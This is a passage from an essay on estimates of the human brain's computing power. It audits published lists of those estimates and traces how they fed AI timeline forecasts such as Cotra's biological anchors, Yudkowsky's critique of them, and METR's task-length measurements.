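Estimates from researchers who run brain simulations differ even more. Carlsmith's review includes, without a derivation, a 2009 figure from Modha of 4×10^16 operations per second for a computer comparable to the brain. This is about 1/25 of what his group estimated would be needed to simulate the cortex. The figure is almost the same as Dawn's speed multiplied by its slowdown factor, before scaling up to a human cortex, but that may be a coincidence.

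In 2012 Markram said that simulating a human brain would take about 10^18 FLOP/s. That looks too low to simulate neurons as detailed as Blue Brain's in real time. With 500 compartments per neuron and ten equations per compartment, a model of 86 billion neurons has 4.3×10^14 equations. Solving them every 0.1 milliseconds means 4.3×10^18 solutions per second, and each solution takes several operations. In 2018 he gave a figure of 4×10^29 FLOP/s for a real-time simulation at the level of molecules, which falls among the roadmap's figures for models of protein complexes. This is more than 11 orders of magnitude above his 2012 figure because it is for a more detailed simulation.

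### Neuromorphic machines

Neuromorphic machines imitate neurons in hardware, as Mead had proposed. They place memory next to many small processors, so the processors don't have to fetch synaptic weights from a distant memory chip when an impulse arrives. IBM's TrueNorth, the chip simulated on Sequoia, appeared in 2014. Scientific American's *Brain inspired computing reaches a new milestone* describes more than 4,000 cores, each with its own memory, processors and wiring in place of synapses, neurons and axons.

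SpiNNaker, built at the University of Manchester, has a million small processor cores of the kind used in mobile phones. Its designers wanted it to simulate up to a billion neurons in real time. *Constructive community race* (2025) cites a real-time simulation on SpiNNaker of one cortical microcircuit, the network under about a square millimetre of the brain's surface. It also cites simulations on other specialised hardware that ran up to 20 times faster than biology. These networks are small enough to avoid much of the long-distance communication that slows whole-brain simulations.

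Western Sydney University announced DeepSouth in 2023 as a computer at the scale of the human brain, due to start in April 2024. It is rated at 228 trillion synaptic operations per second. Whether that matches the brain depends on the assumed firing rate. If a brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and its neurons fire at Carlsmith's estimate of 0.1 to 1 impulse per second, it performs 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic operations per second, a range that includes DeepSouth's speed. At 10 impulses per second, it would perform at least 10^15, over four times DeepSouth's maximum.

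Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, holds up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and draws at most 2,600 watts. Darwin Monkey, announced by China's Zhejiang University in 2025, has over 2 billion neurons and over 100 billion synapses and uses about 2,000 watts. The university compared it to a macaque's brain, but a macaque has about 6 billion neurons. Both machines fall much further short of real brains in synapses than in neurons. Darwin Monkey has roughly 50 synapses per neuron and Hala Point about 110. Hala Point has over 1% of the human brain's neurons but only about 0.1% of its synapses, even using the low estimate of 10^14 synapses in the human brain.

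In a synaptic operation on one of these chips, an impulse arrives with the address of the neuron that sent it, and the chip looks up a weight of perhaps 8 bits and adds it to the receiving neuron's running total. An ordinary computer can do the addition in one FLOP, but it also has to find the weight and the destination in memory, and a rating in FLOP/s doesn't count those steps. The chip may not be able to do the high-precision arithmetic that FLOP/s measures.

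Counts of synaptic operations also leave out the work of updating each neuron. Intel lists the two separately for Hala Point, at 380 trillion synaptic operations and 240 trillion neuron operations per second. It gives a third rating of 20,000 trillion operations per second for the 8-bit arithmetic used in conventional AI programs. The third rating is more than 50 times the first, so a comparison of Hala Point with a human brain depends heavily on which rating is treated as FLOP/s.

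### Why a network of the right size doesn't behave like a brain

The human-scale simulations have about as many neurons as a human brain, but they don't reproduce the connections of any actual person. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams for only nine worms and two fruit flies, according to Schons, and the largest piece of rodent brain they have imaged is about a cubic millimetre. They use statistics to fill in the connections they haven't mapped. A simulated network can therefore have the right average number of connections between two regions and still lack the particular ones that store a memory or control a movement.

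Zanichelli and colleagues point out that wiring diagrams rarely include the molecular information needed to work out how strong a synapse is or how easily a neuron fires. Recordings of neural activity could help set these values, but no one has simultaneously recorded every impulse from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain. Most models also omit neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond, and few connect the simulated brain to a body.

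The worm *C. elegans* is the clearest evidence that size and speed are not enough for an accurate simulation. It has about 300 neurons, and researchers have had its wiring diagram since 1986. At Schons's estimate of 1 to 10 million operations per second per neuron, a real-time simulation needs at most 3×10^9 operations per second, which a laptop can easily supply. Yet Schons describes the behaviour of existing worm models as limited and often inaccurate.

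Diesmann's reason for building large networks anyway is that they can do "qualitatively different things" from small ones, as he told New Scientist in remarks that Futurism quotes. If he is right, some features of brain activity will appear only in full-size simulations, however well researchers understand small circuits.

Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting complete data on worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies first, to learn which biological details a model needs. A fruit fly model already suggests that good wiring data can make up for simple neurons. The model connects more than 127,000 simple neurons according to a real fly's wiring diagram, and its activity matches what biologists know about feeding and grooming circuits. Markram's objection to point neurons may therefore matter less for some behaviours than for others.

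## Lists of published estimates and how a central value was chosen, 2008 to 2020

Most later readers probably found these figures in a list rather than in the original papers. Four lists contain most of the figures. Sandberg and Bostrom compiled the first for an appendix to their 2008 roadmap, and the other three borrow from it. Martins, Erlhagen and Freitas adapted part of it for their 2012 paper on medical robots, *Non-Destructive Whole-Brain Monitoring Using Nanorobots*. AI Impacts reproduced it on a web page and has not substantially reviewed the literature since 2015. Carlsmith drew on the 2008 and 2012 lists for his 2020 review.

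| List | Contents | Units | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 18 entries, 13 with a processing rate | Mixed | None |
| Martins and colleagues | 16 processing rates | Mostly bits/s or operations/s | 1.48×10^11 to 3.2×10^29 bits/s |
| AI Impacts | The 2008 list, three of the roadmap's emulation levels, Drexler's estimate and one of its own | FLOP/s | 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s |
| Carlsmith | About 30 estimates, grouped by method | Mostly as published | None |

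Sandberg and Bostrom included nearly every estimate they found, even ones that could not be right. The memory estimates they listed range from about 10^9 bits, which the psychologist Thomas Landauer inferred from experiments on how fast people learn, to 10^8432 bits. They noted that the second figure far exceeds the physical limit on how much information matter can hold.

AI Impacts warned that it had not reviewed the 2008 entries and that some did not look credible, but both ends of its headline range come from them. The top is Tuszynski's figure for microtubules, and the bottom is the low end of Merkle's calculation from the retina, although Merkle concluded that the brain's power was at least 10^13. Von Neumann's 10^11 bits per second would have extended the range downwards, but the 2008 list includes only his estimate of memory. Without the two entries that count molecules, the highest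 estimate in the 2008 list would be about 10^18, and the list's range would shrink from 16 orders of magnitude to six.

### Converting the units

Sandberg and Bostrom said they had converted units to FLOP/s and bits whenever possible. Their column of processing rates still mixes FLOP/s, MIPS, bits, terabytes and synaptic operations. They had a good reason not to convert MIPS, because they had compared the two ratings for real computers and found that the ratio varied by at least a factor of 100. The cautious formula they used to forecast computer performance implies this conversion:

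millions of FLOP/s = 2.3 × MIPS^0.8

That conversion gives about 6×10^12 FLOP/s for Moravec's 100 million MIPS, but it requires extrapolating far beyond the computers in the data. Martins and colleagues listed his estimate as 10^14 FLOP/s, which treats every instruction as one FLOP.

Martins and colleagues converted figures in FLOP/s to bits per second by multiplying by 32, the number of bits in a standard floating point number, but left figures in synaptic operations unchanged. Kurzweil's 2×10^16 FLOP/s became 6.4×10^17 bits per second, while an estimate of 10^16 synaptic operations per second by the computer scientist Alan Dix stayed at 10^16. This widened the gap between the two estimates from a factor of two to a factor of 64. Robert Freitas, the paper's third author, had converted in the other direction in 1996, using 64 bits, but the list omits his 1996 estimate.

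Carlsmith mostly kept each author's unit and said he had not investigated how the units compare. One of his entries, from Izhikevich, is a million processors running at 384 gigahertz.

### Checking the entries against their sources

The 2008 list correctly gives Tuszynski's estimate as 10^28 and Thagard's as 10^23, but the main text of Carlsmith's review gives 10^21 for both. The published version of Tuszynski's talk (2006) ends its calculation with "ten to the 28th flops per brain". The endnotes to Carlsmith's review, on Open Philanthropy's website, quote that sentence and Thagard's 10^23. The error may come from Dettmers's estimate, which follows in the same passage and is 10^21.

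The 2008 entry for an author named Seitz contains a larger error. It lists 50 to 200 billion neurons, 20,000 shared synapses per neuron and 40 impulses per second, but gives a total of only 2×10^12 synaptic operations per second. That is exactly 50 billion × 40, so whoever did the sum apparently forgot the synapses. If "shared" means that each synapse belongs to two neurons, there are 10,000 synapses for each neuron, and the lowest neuron count gives:

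50 billion neurons × 10,000 synapses × 40 impulses per second = 2×10^16 synaptic operations per second

Martins and colleagues also give 2×10^16 and cite a 2007 work by Seitz. The memory figure in the 2008 entry supports that number too, since 50 billion neurons with 10,000 synapses each, at 8 bits per synapse, need 4×10^15 bits. The total in the 2008 list is therefore too low by a factor of 10,000. Carlsmith looked briefly for Seitz's original work, could not find it, and moved the entry to an endnote.

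Several smaller errors turn up when the sums are redone:

- Martins and colleagues give von Neumann's rate as 1.48×10^11 bits per second, but his book has 1.4×10^11. They seem to have divided his lifetime memory total by exactly 60 years, which he had rounded up to 2×10^9 seconds.
- The 2008 list says Moravec's method produces neurons of 1,000 MIPS. That was his figure for the whole retina. A brain of 100 billion such neurons would run at 10^20 instructions per second.
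- The last entry in the 2008 list, a model with 10,000 compartments per neuron, needs 1.12×10^17 bits of memory, not the 1.12×10^28 shown. The difference is a factor of 10^11, as if someone had multiplied by the number of neurons twice.
- Sarpeshkar's 1997 estimate uses 240 trillion synapses for "each cortex" and doubles the total. In 2010 he used 240 trillion for the whole brain.
- Sandberg's 2016 upper limit, about 2×10^22 operations per second in Carlsmith's list, comes from dividing 20 watts by 1.3×10^-21 joules, less than half the minimum that Landauer's principle sets at body temperature. That value is what the formula yields with the base-10 logarithm of 2 instead of the natural logarithm. Correcting it reduces the limit to 6.7×10^21.

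The lists also omit or misplace information even where their arithmetic is correct. *Brain limits*, the web version of Merkle's article, gives three estimates, and the 2008 list omits the simplest, which is 10^16 from counting synapses. The list also puts his overall range of 10^13 to 10^16 beside the energy estimate, where it looks like that estimate's margin of error.

### What the median depends on

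The AI Impacts page on FLOP/s gives only the range, though a median of 10^18 FLOP/s is sometimes attributed to AI Impacts. The confusion may have arisen because the page gives 10^18 as the roadmap's requirement for a spiking network. The list that AI Impacts reproduced has a much lower median.

The table below sorts its 13 processing rates, ignores the differences between units and takes the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale. The last column changes one assumption. It recalculates the six estimates that multiply synapses by a rate of activity, using one impulse per second for all of them. (For Seitz it uses the corrected count of 5×10^14 synapses.)

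| Entry in the 2008 list | Rate per second, as listed | At one impulse per second |
|---|---|---|
| Seitz | 2×10^12 | 5×10^14 |
| Merkle, from the retina | 10^13 | 10^13 |
| Freitas | 10^14 | 10^13 |
| Moravec | 10^14 | 10^14 |
| Merkle, from energy | 2×10^15 | 2×10^15 |
| Dix | 10^16 | 10^14 |
| Kurzweil | 2×10^16 | 10^14 |
| Malickas | 3×10^16 | 10^14 |
| Bostrom | 10^17 | 2.5×10^15 |
| Fiala | 2.6×10^17 | 2.6×10^17 |
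| Compartment model | 1.2×10^18 | 1.2×10^18 |
| Thagard | 10^23 | 10^23 |
| Tuszynski | 10^28 | 10^28 |
| **Median of all 13** | **2×10^16** | **5×10^14** |
| **Median without Thagard and Tuszynski** | **10^16** | **10^14** |

Errors in individual entries have little effect on the median. Removing the protein and microtubule estimates only halves it, and correcting the figure for Seitz leaves the median of all 13 at 2×10^16. An average is much more sensitive to them. The ordinary mean of the 13 rates is about 8×10^26, nearly all of it from Tuszynski, while averaging the exponents gives about 10^17.

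But the median is not robust against an error that many authors share. Lowering the assumed firing rate divides the median by 40, or by 100 if the two molecular estimates are left out. A median is useful when errors are independent, because estimates that are too high tend to offset estimates that are too low. Here six authors did the same multiplication, and five of them assumed at least 40 impulses per second. If their estimates were all too high for the same reason, adding a seventh like them would make the median look better supported without making it more accurate. The number of entries also depends on the compiler's choices. Merkle has two, and the roadmap's authors included two of their own, Bostrom's 1998 estimate and the compartment model.

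The 2012 list has almost the same median, about 2×10^16 if its figures keep their original units. Most of the entries are the same, so the similar median is not independent confirmation.

Carlsmith cautioned that the synapse-counting estimates differ mainly in their synapse counts and firing rates, so if the basic approach is wrong, none of them is a good guide. Instead of averaging the published estimates, he made his own, and came to think that 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough. An estimate near the middle of the range is not necessarily sound. His endnotes include a 2013 blog post whose author, Adams, reached about 10^15 FLOP/s using a neuron count that was wrong by a factor of 100.

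### Martins and colleagues' own estimate

Martins and colleagues hoped that tiny robots, one at every synapse, could one day monitor a living brain, and wanted to know how much data the robots would have to handle. They divided neurons into three types rather than assuming one firing rate for the whole brain. Regular-spiking cells fire slowly, fast-spiking cells fire quickly, and bursting cells fire in clusters. For each brain region, they combined the proportions of the three types with their average firing rates and multiplied the result by the number of synapses.

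For the cerebral cortex, they assumed 54% regular-spiking, 43% bursting and 3% fast-spiking cells. Their published total matches average rates of 7.5, 30 and 50 impulses per second:

(0.54 × 7.5) + (0.43 × 30) + (0.03 × 50) = 18.45 impulses per second

18.45 × 1.64×10^14 synapses = 3.03×10^15 impulses per second arriving at synapses

Adding the other regions brought the total to 4.31×10^15 impulses per second. They then estimated how much information each impulse carries. They thought its shape carried information as well as its timing, so they multiplied the timing information by 3.5. This gave an average of about 13 bits per impulse and a total of 5.52×10^16 bits per second for the whole brain.

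They gave a margin of error of about 20%, which is far too narrow. The studies they cite put the timing information alone at 0.01 to 10 bits per impulse. The firing rates are also for neurons receiving suitable stimulation. The paper's own averages for the waking state are 9.4, 15.0 and 23.7 impulses per second, which would reduce the total for the cortex by a third. Carlsmith's range of 0.1 to 1 would reduce it by a factor of 18 to 185.

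Martins and colleagues acknowledged that one robot per synapse might collect redundant data, because thousands of synapses receive impulses from the same neuron. Their figure is therefore more useful for planning the robots' data links than for measuring how much distinct information the brain handles. It also looks too large beside estimates in FLOP/s, because it counts bits. At the 32 bits per FLOP that they used to convert other people's estimates, it equals 1.7×10^15 FLOP/s.

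### AI Impacts' estimate from signal traffic

AI Impacts wanted an estimate that did not require deciding how many operations the brain performs. It therefore used TEPS, the measure of how fast a computer follows links through a network. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* treats neurons as the points of a network and synapses as the links, so each impulse that arrives at a synapse counts as one traversal:

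1.8×10^14 to 3.2×10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 impulses per second = 1.8×10^13 to 6.4×10^14 TEPS

AI Impacts had reasons to think that communication limits what the brain can do. In large computers, moving data often costs more than arithmetic, and the group estimated that the brain uses at least 10% of its energy to send signals. Impulses are also easier to count than operations. In November 2014 the best computer measured in traversed edges per second (TEPS), Sequoia, reached 2.3×10^13 TEPS, just inside the range for the brain. At the prices of the time, matching the brain would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 per hour. AI Impacts expected the cost to fall below $100 per hour in roughly seven to fourteen years.

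The comparison assumes that following a link in the test is equivalent to sending an impulse, and it leaves out communication inside neurons. The test networks have about 32 links per point, while AI Impacts put the brain's average at 3,600 to 6,400 per neuron. The group thought this would make only a small difference, because the test's running time depends mainly on the total number of links.

The eight supercomputers that AI Impacts used for the conversion to FLOP/s had a median of 1.9 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s:

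1.8×10^13 TEPS ÷ 1.9×10^9 × 10^12 = about 10^16 FLOP/s

6.4×10^14 TEPS ÷ 1.9×10^9 × 10^12 = about 3×10^17 FLOP/s

(The accompanying text quotes the mean, 1.7 billion, which would raise both results by about 12%.)

AI Impacts' estimate starts by multiplying the number of synapses by their firing rate, as earlier estimates did, although AI Impacts described its measure as relatively independent of them. Its firing rates are lower than almost all others on the lists, but its result in FLOP/s is high because its conversion allows about 530 FLOPs for each impulse at a synapse, compared with Carlsmith's 1 to 100.

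The figure of 530 describes supercomputers, so if their designers had doubled the arithmetic units without changing the communication links, the same method would have doubled the estimate for the brain. Carlsmith had not vetted the method. When he compared the brain's communication with that of a single V100 graphics chip instead, he got 10^14 FLOP/s or less. The original figure in TEPS avoids this problem. AI Impacts suggested reading it as the least communication a computer would need to simulate the brain's neurons, connections and impulses.

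## Brain estimates in AI forecasts, 2020 to 2026

Moravec and Kurzweil based their forecasts on the year when cheap hardware would match the brain. When Carlsmith reviewed the evidence in 2020, Open Philanthropy wanted a brain figure to help estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI system. Training a system means running it many times (DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero trained on about 5 million games of Go), so the computation needed to run it affects the computation needed to train it. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his work for one of several inputs to her forecast of when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

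### Cotra's biological anchors

In a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra estimated how much computation this training would take with the methods of the time. The simplest of her comparisons, or anchors, treats growing up as the brain's training. Carlsmith thought 10^15 FLOP/s was probably enough to match the brain, and 32 years is about 10^9 seconds:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

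Cotra's own values were much higher. A 2022 summary by the research group Epoch AI gives about 10^27 FLOP for this "lifetime anchor" and a final median of 10^28. The first figure must already include a large upward correction. One reason for the increase is that things people build tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. Another is that a low requirement would have made it quite likely that a system as large as AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game StarCraft, would be transformative, which it wasn't.

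Cotra put most weight on three anchors that use the brain figure to set the size of a neural network. She allowed 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second", ten times Carlsmith's figure, in case AI is less efficient than the brain. A subjective second is the time in which the network takes in as much data as a person does in one second (three or four words, for a language model). She estimated that such a network would have about 3×10^14 parameters (adjustable numbers) and need roughly 10^13 training examples.

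The three anchors differ in how much experience each example takes, which Cotra called the effective horizon length. A model that predicts the next word finds out almost at once whether it was right, but one that learns to run a company might have to wait months. The middle anchor covers 1,000 to 1,000,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes to 12 days. With a value near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale:

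10^16 FLOP per second × 10^13 examples × 3×10^4 seconds per example = 3×10^33 FLOP

The published median for this anchor is ten times higher.

| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, 1 to 10^3 seconds per example | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Brain's processing rate, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
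| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, 10^3 to 10^6 seconds | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, 10^6 to 10^9 seconds | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% was for the possibility that every anchor was far too low. Only the evolution anchor doesn't depend on the human brain's computing power. For that anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm. A total of 10^41 FLOP over 600 million years, or 2×10^16 seconds, comes to about 5,000 FLOP/s per animal.

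To turn these requirements into dates, Cotra assumed that the computation needed would halve every two to three years as algorithms improved, and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. She expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. The model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

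### How much the brain figure mattered

An error in the brain figure has a larger effect in this model than in Moravec's. Cotra assumed that the number of training examples grows as the number of parameters to the power of 0.8. For the three network anchors, a brain figure ten times higher therefore means ten times as much computation per subjective second and 6.3 times as many examples, or 63 times as much computation in total.

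Even so, other inputs mattered more. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares Cotra's assumptions with data from 2020 to 2025. She had expected "effective compute", computation adjusted for better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold per year, but it grew 10.7-fold. A 63-fold increase in the computing requirement delays the forecast by a little over three years at the slower rate and by less than two at the faster one.

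Over six years, the difference between the two growth rates amounts to a factor of nearly 700. The brain figure would have to be wrong by a factor of almost 40 to produce an error that large in the network anchors.

Most of the error came from the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this than on any other main component of the model. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to reach a fixed score had halved every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because researchers can aim directly at a benchmark, while nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model. Algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, faster than even the study's rate of about 1.7 times per year.

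Later revisions mostly kept the same brain estimate. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, partly because she had decided that automating AI research would be enough to transform the world. She expected this to require a smaller model and shorter training examples than automating all of science. Tom Davidson's 2023 model added the effect of AI speeding up AI research. Its median was 2043 according to Alexander, or 2040 according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). With newer data on computation and algorithms, Davidson's model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

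One revision to Cotra's forecast exposed a weakness in starting from the size of the brain. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that language models train most efficiently with a smaller network and more data than people had thought. Cotra had based the size of her network on the brain, so the finding raised her estimate of the data it needed and pushed her forecast later. Readers thought it odd that a more efficient way to train models should delay AI. One suggested that brains may be larger than an efficient learner needs to be, because a person, unlike a company training a model, can't collect much more data to learn from. If so, a machine could match the brain with a smaller network and fewer FLOP/s.

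### The anchors and actual training runs

GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. Google's PaLM, released in 2022, took 2.5×10^24, more than the roughly 10^24 FLOP obtained by multiplying the brain figure by the length of a childhood. According to Astral Codex Ten, the computation used for training grew 3.6-fold per year from 2020 to 2025, not counting gains from better algorithms. If that rate continued, the largest runs of 2026 would take about 2×10^26 FLOP, which is 200 times the childhood figure but a fiftieth of Cotra's lifetime median.

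Counting better algorithms changes the comparison, because Cotra's medians assume the methods of 2020. At her rate of progress, 2×10^26 FLOP in 2026 would match about 10^27 FLOP in 2020, still well short of the lifetime anchor. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, it would match about 1.5×10^29 FLOP, which is past the lifetime anchor but nearly 700 times below the short-horizon one.

Alexander argues that events have ruled out an anchor based on seconds of experience, since AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds, yet general human-level AI has not arrived. But Cotra's horizon is the experience needed for one training example, not the length of a task the finished model can do. By this estimate, training runs also haven't reached the 10^32 FLOP that the short-horizon anchor requires, so its prediction is still untested.

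### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected forecasts based on brain estimates in 2021. He wrote an imaginary dialogue in which he tells Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others that they all make the same mistake. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when a computer can draw 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy too differently for that comparison to help, and Yudkowsky thought they also use computation too differently.

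In his view, the arrival date depends on how much hardware is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much hardware they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first. He expected a well-designed machine to need less computing power than the brain figure, because neurons can perform only about a hundred steps in sequence in the time it takes to recognise something, while a chip can perform billions per second. A brain may therefore need huge numbers of parallel operations to do what a chip could do with fewer sequential ones. But that doesn't tell forecasters when AI will arrive, since nobody knows when engineers will find the better design.

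Cotra's model included improving algorithms, but Yudkowsky thought it treated them too simply. He argued that if better algorithms only halve the computation needed every two or three years, programmers with the knowledge of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 Go program, with about 8 to 16 times as much computing power. He found that absurd, because those programmers didn't know how to train the deep networks that AlphaGo relied on.

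Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, answered Yudkowsky in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He said Cotra's model didn't assume that anyone would build AI in the way she described. He argued that once a brute-force method becomes affordable, somebody will use it or a cheaper one, so the calculation gives a rough latest date. Karnofsky had made the same case on his blog, Cold Takes, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He also defended Moravec's 1988 forecast of human-level AI between 2010 and 2020, which he found impressive compared with the common assumption that such AI was nowhere near.

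This reply assumes that the brute-force method works. Yudkowsky suspected it wouldn't, and that a scaled-up GPT would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something close to the GPT design probably would work, given enough computation and decades of further innovation. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-founded the AI Futures Project, gave little weight to brain-sized networks but still thought 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough, by some route, with the methods of 2020. Cotra put the chance at about 50%.

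So far, progress supports Karnofsky on this point. Neural networks have improved far beyond GPT-3, and Alexander sees no change since 2021 large enough to count as the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected. In his view, the 2024 shift to models that compute for longer before answering was a smaller change. But Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner than Cotra's median, and the input representing growing knowledge contributed most to her forecast's error.

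### Newer brain figures

In 2022, Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI hardware, used 10^14 FLOP/s for the brain. Over 10^9 seconds, that comes to 10^23 FLOP, about a third of the 3×10^23 he gave for training GPT-3. He judged GPT-3 equivalent to at most a tenth of the brain, mainly the areas that handle language, and concluded that the brain learned at least ten times as efficiently as GPT-3.

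Cannell also warned against relying on FLOP/s alone. A single graphics chip roughly matched his estimate of the brain's processing rate but had about a thousandth of the brain's memory and memory bandwidth. He estimated that a brain-sized network would need about a thousand chips, which could run a thousand copies of it at human speed but not one copy a thousand times faster.

Cannell believed that brains are close to the physical limits of efficiency. One reader replied that because brains are slow, they may be efficient at methods that a faster machine doesn't need. The reader gave the example of a programmer who must store a giant table of answers to calculate a sine in two clock cycles, but could use a short formula if given 200. In 2023 the AI researcher Steven Byrnes also thought that 10^14 FLOP/s would probably be enough for a machine with human abilities.

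Estimates for simulating the brain's biology remain far higher. Zanichelli and colleagues give 1.4×10^19 FLOP/s for a real-time model that divides each neuron into five compartments, with synapses accounting for 98% of the computation. Updating synapses only when impulses arrive and using lower-precision numbers might cut this to between 3×10^17 and 10^18 FLOP/s. Memory then becomes the main constraint, because storing the state of the synapses takes at least 3 petabytes. That would fill the memory of 37,500 Nvidia H100 chips, which together can perform about 2.5×10^18 FLOP/s, more than the reduced estimate requires.

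### Measured task length replaces the brain

By 2025 forecasters could measure what AI systems did instead of guessing how much computation the systems would need. The research organisation METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

The AI Futures Project wrote in December 2025 that forecasts based on the brain had a surprisingly good record, but that extrapolating METR's results now gave better evidence. Its own model still uses effective compute. The group chooses a time horizon at which AI could do all of a company's coding, then extrapolates the trend to estimate how much effective compute reaching it would take, without using the brain's processing rate.

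Others extrapolate time horizons directly. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) assumes that they double every 170 days and predicts that AI will complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. Cotra, who now works at METR, also uses this measure. In January 2026, when the record was about five hours, she predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, although the true value could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

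Forecasts based on these measurements can change quickly. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a median forecast of mid-2032 for AI that could do all of a leading company's coding. Eleven months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said that a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. Their main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration.

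The new measure is also uncertain, because benchmark tasks may be tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated time horizons with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times longer than the tasks models could handle at OpenAI and 41 times longer than those at Google. At the doubling time of 170 days that Redwood Research assumed, a factor of 33 corresponds to a delay of about 28 months, but Naam found that the gap was growing, so the delay could be longer.

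### What current AI implies about the brain

Working backwards from a successful AI system to the brain's computing power requires knowing how efficiently the system learned compared with a person. Suppose a future model matches everything an adult can do, and its training took 10^26 FLOP. Dividing by the 10^9 seconds of growing up gives 10^17 FLOP/s, which is the brain's rate only if the model learned exactly as efficiently as a person does. If people learn 100 times as efficiently, the rate is 10^15 FLOP/s, and if 10,000 times, 10^13. All three lie within Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Language models train on far more text than anyone could read. This suggests that people learn more efficiently, at least from text, but it doesn't show how much computation the brain spends on each word.

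The computation needed to run a model is a better guide to how much is enough. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and uses about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). At five tokens per second, close to human reading speed, it needs 1.75×10^12 FLOP/s. Companies rarely publish the size of their latest models, but one that used a trillion parameters for each token would need 10^13 FLOP/s at the same speed and 10^15 at 500 tokens per second. The result therefore depends on what speed counts as human, which is hard to decide for a model that writes thousands of words of reasoning before it answers.

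If a model does a job as well as a person while running at 10^13 FLOP/s, then 10^13 FLOP/s is enough for that job. This is evidence against treating a very high brain estimate as the minimum for AI, as Dettmers did with his 10^21 FLOP/s. His estimate of the computation neurons perform could still be right, since a machine may reach the same result with less computation. The model's success also doesn't show how much computing power is needed for abilities it lacks, such as controlling a body or learning a new skill from a few examples. A model's failures are even less informative, because it may need more computing power or only a better program.

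## Did the estimates rise as computers caught up?

Some readers suspect that authors raise their estimates of the brain's computing power whenever computers get close to them, so that a machine equal to the brain always stays some years away. If so, the estimates follow the history of computers, and we can learn little about brains from them. A rough test is to divide each estimate by the speed of the fastest computer at the time. If authors keep the brain ahead, this ratio should stay well above one and change little from decade to decade.

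### Who has noticed a drift

A reviewer of Moravec's book *Robot* remarked that neuroscientists keep revising the brain's complexity upward. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky's dialogue with an imaginary Moravec, makes a similar point about critics. The imaginary Moravec admits that his estimate of 10^13 might be wrong by three orders of magnitude, which could delay human-level AI from 2010 to 2020. When Yudkowsky's character points out that an error in the other direction would move the date to 2000, Moravec answers that people don't usually argue that his estimate is too high. A third character suggests that it is too low, because intelligence might require simulating the brain's neurotransmitters one by one.

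The clearest example is a TechRadar article from 2011, when Japan's K computer was approaching 10 petaflops (10^16 FLOP/s), the estimate for the brain that Kurzweil had made famous. TechRadar wrote that some pundits put the brain at 10 petaflops, but that this seemed too low. It gave the consensus as at least 100 petaflops, with some estimates as high as 1,000. At 100 petaflops, the brain had about twice the computing power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined.

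TechRadar didn't explain where the higher figures came from, but both were older than the K computer. Bostrom had published 10^17 in 1998, and 10^18 appears in the 2008 roadmap and in IBM's 2009 estimate for simulating the cortex. With so many figures already published, a writer could raise the target by picking a higher one, without anyone revising an estimate.

Seven years later, another journalist chose a lower estimate. Mother Jones' *Human Power Computers Are Not Too Far Over the Horizon* (2018) gave "roughly the consensus estimate" as 30 petaflops, when the fastest computer, Summit, already ran at 122 petaflops. The journalist still put true AI two or three decades away, considering software the main obstacle. The journalist also thought computers with the brain's power needed to become cheap enough for almost any AI researcher to afford, which would take another decade or so.

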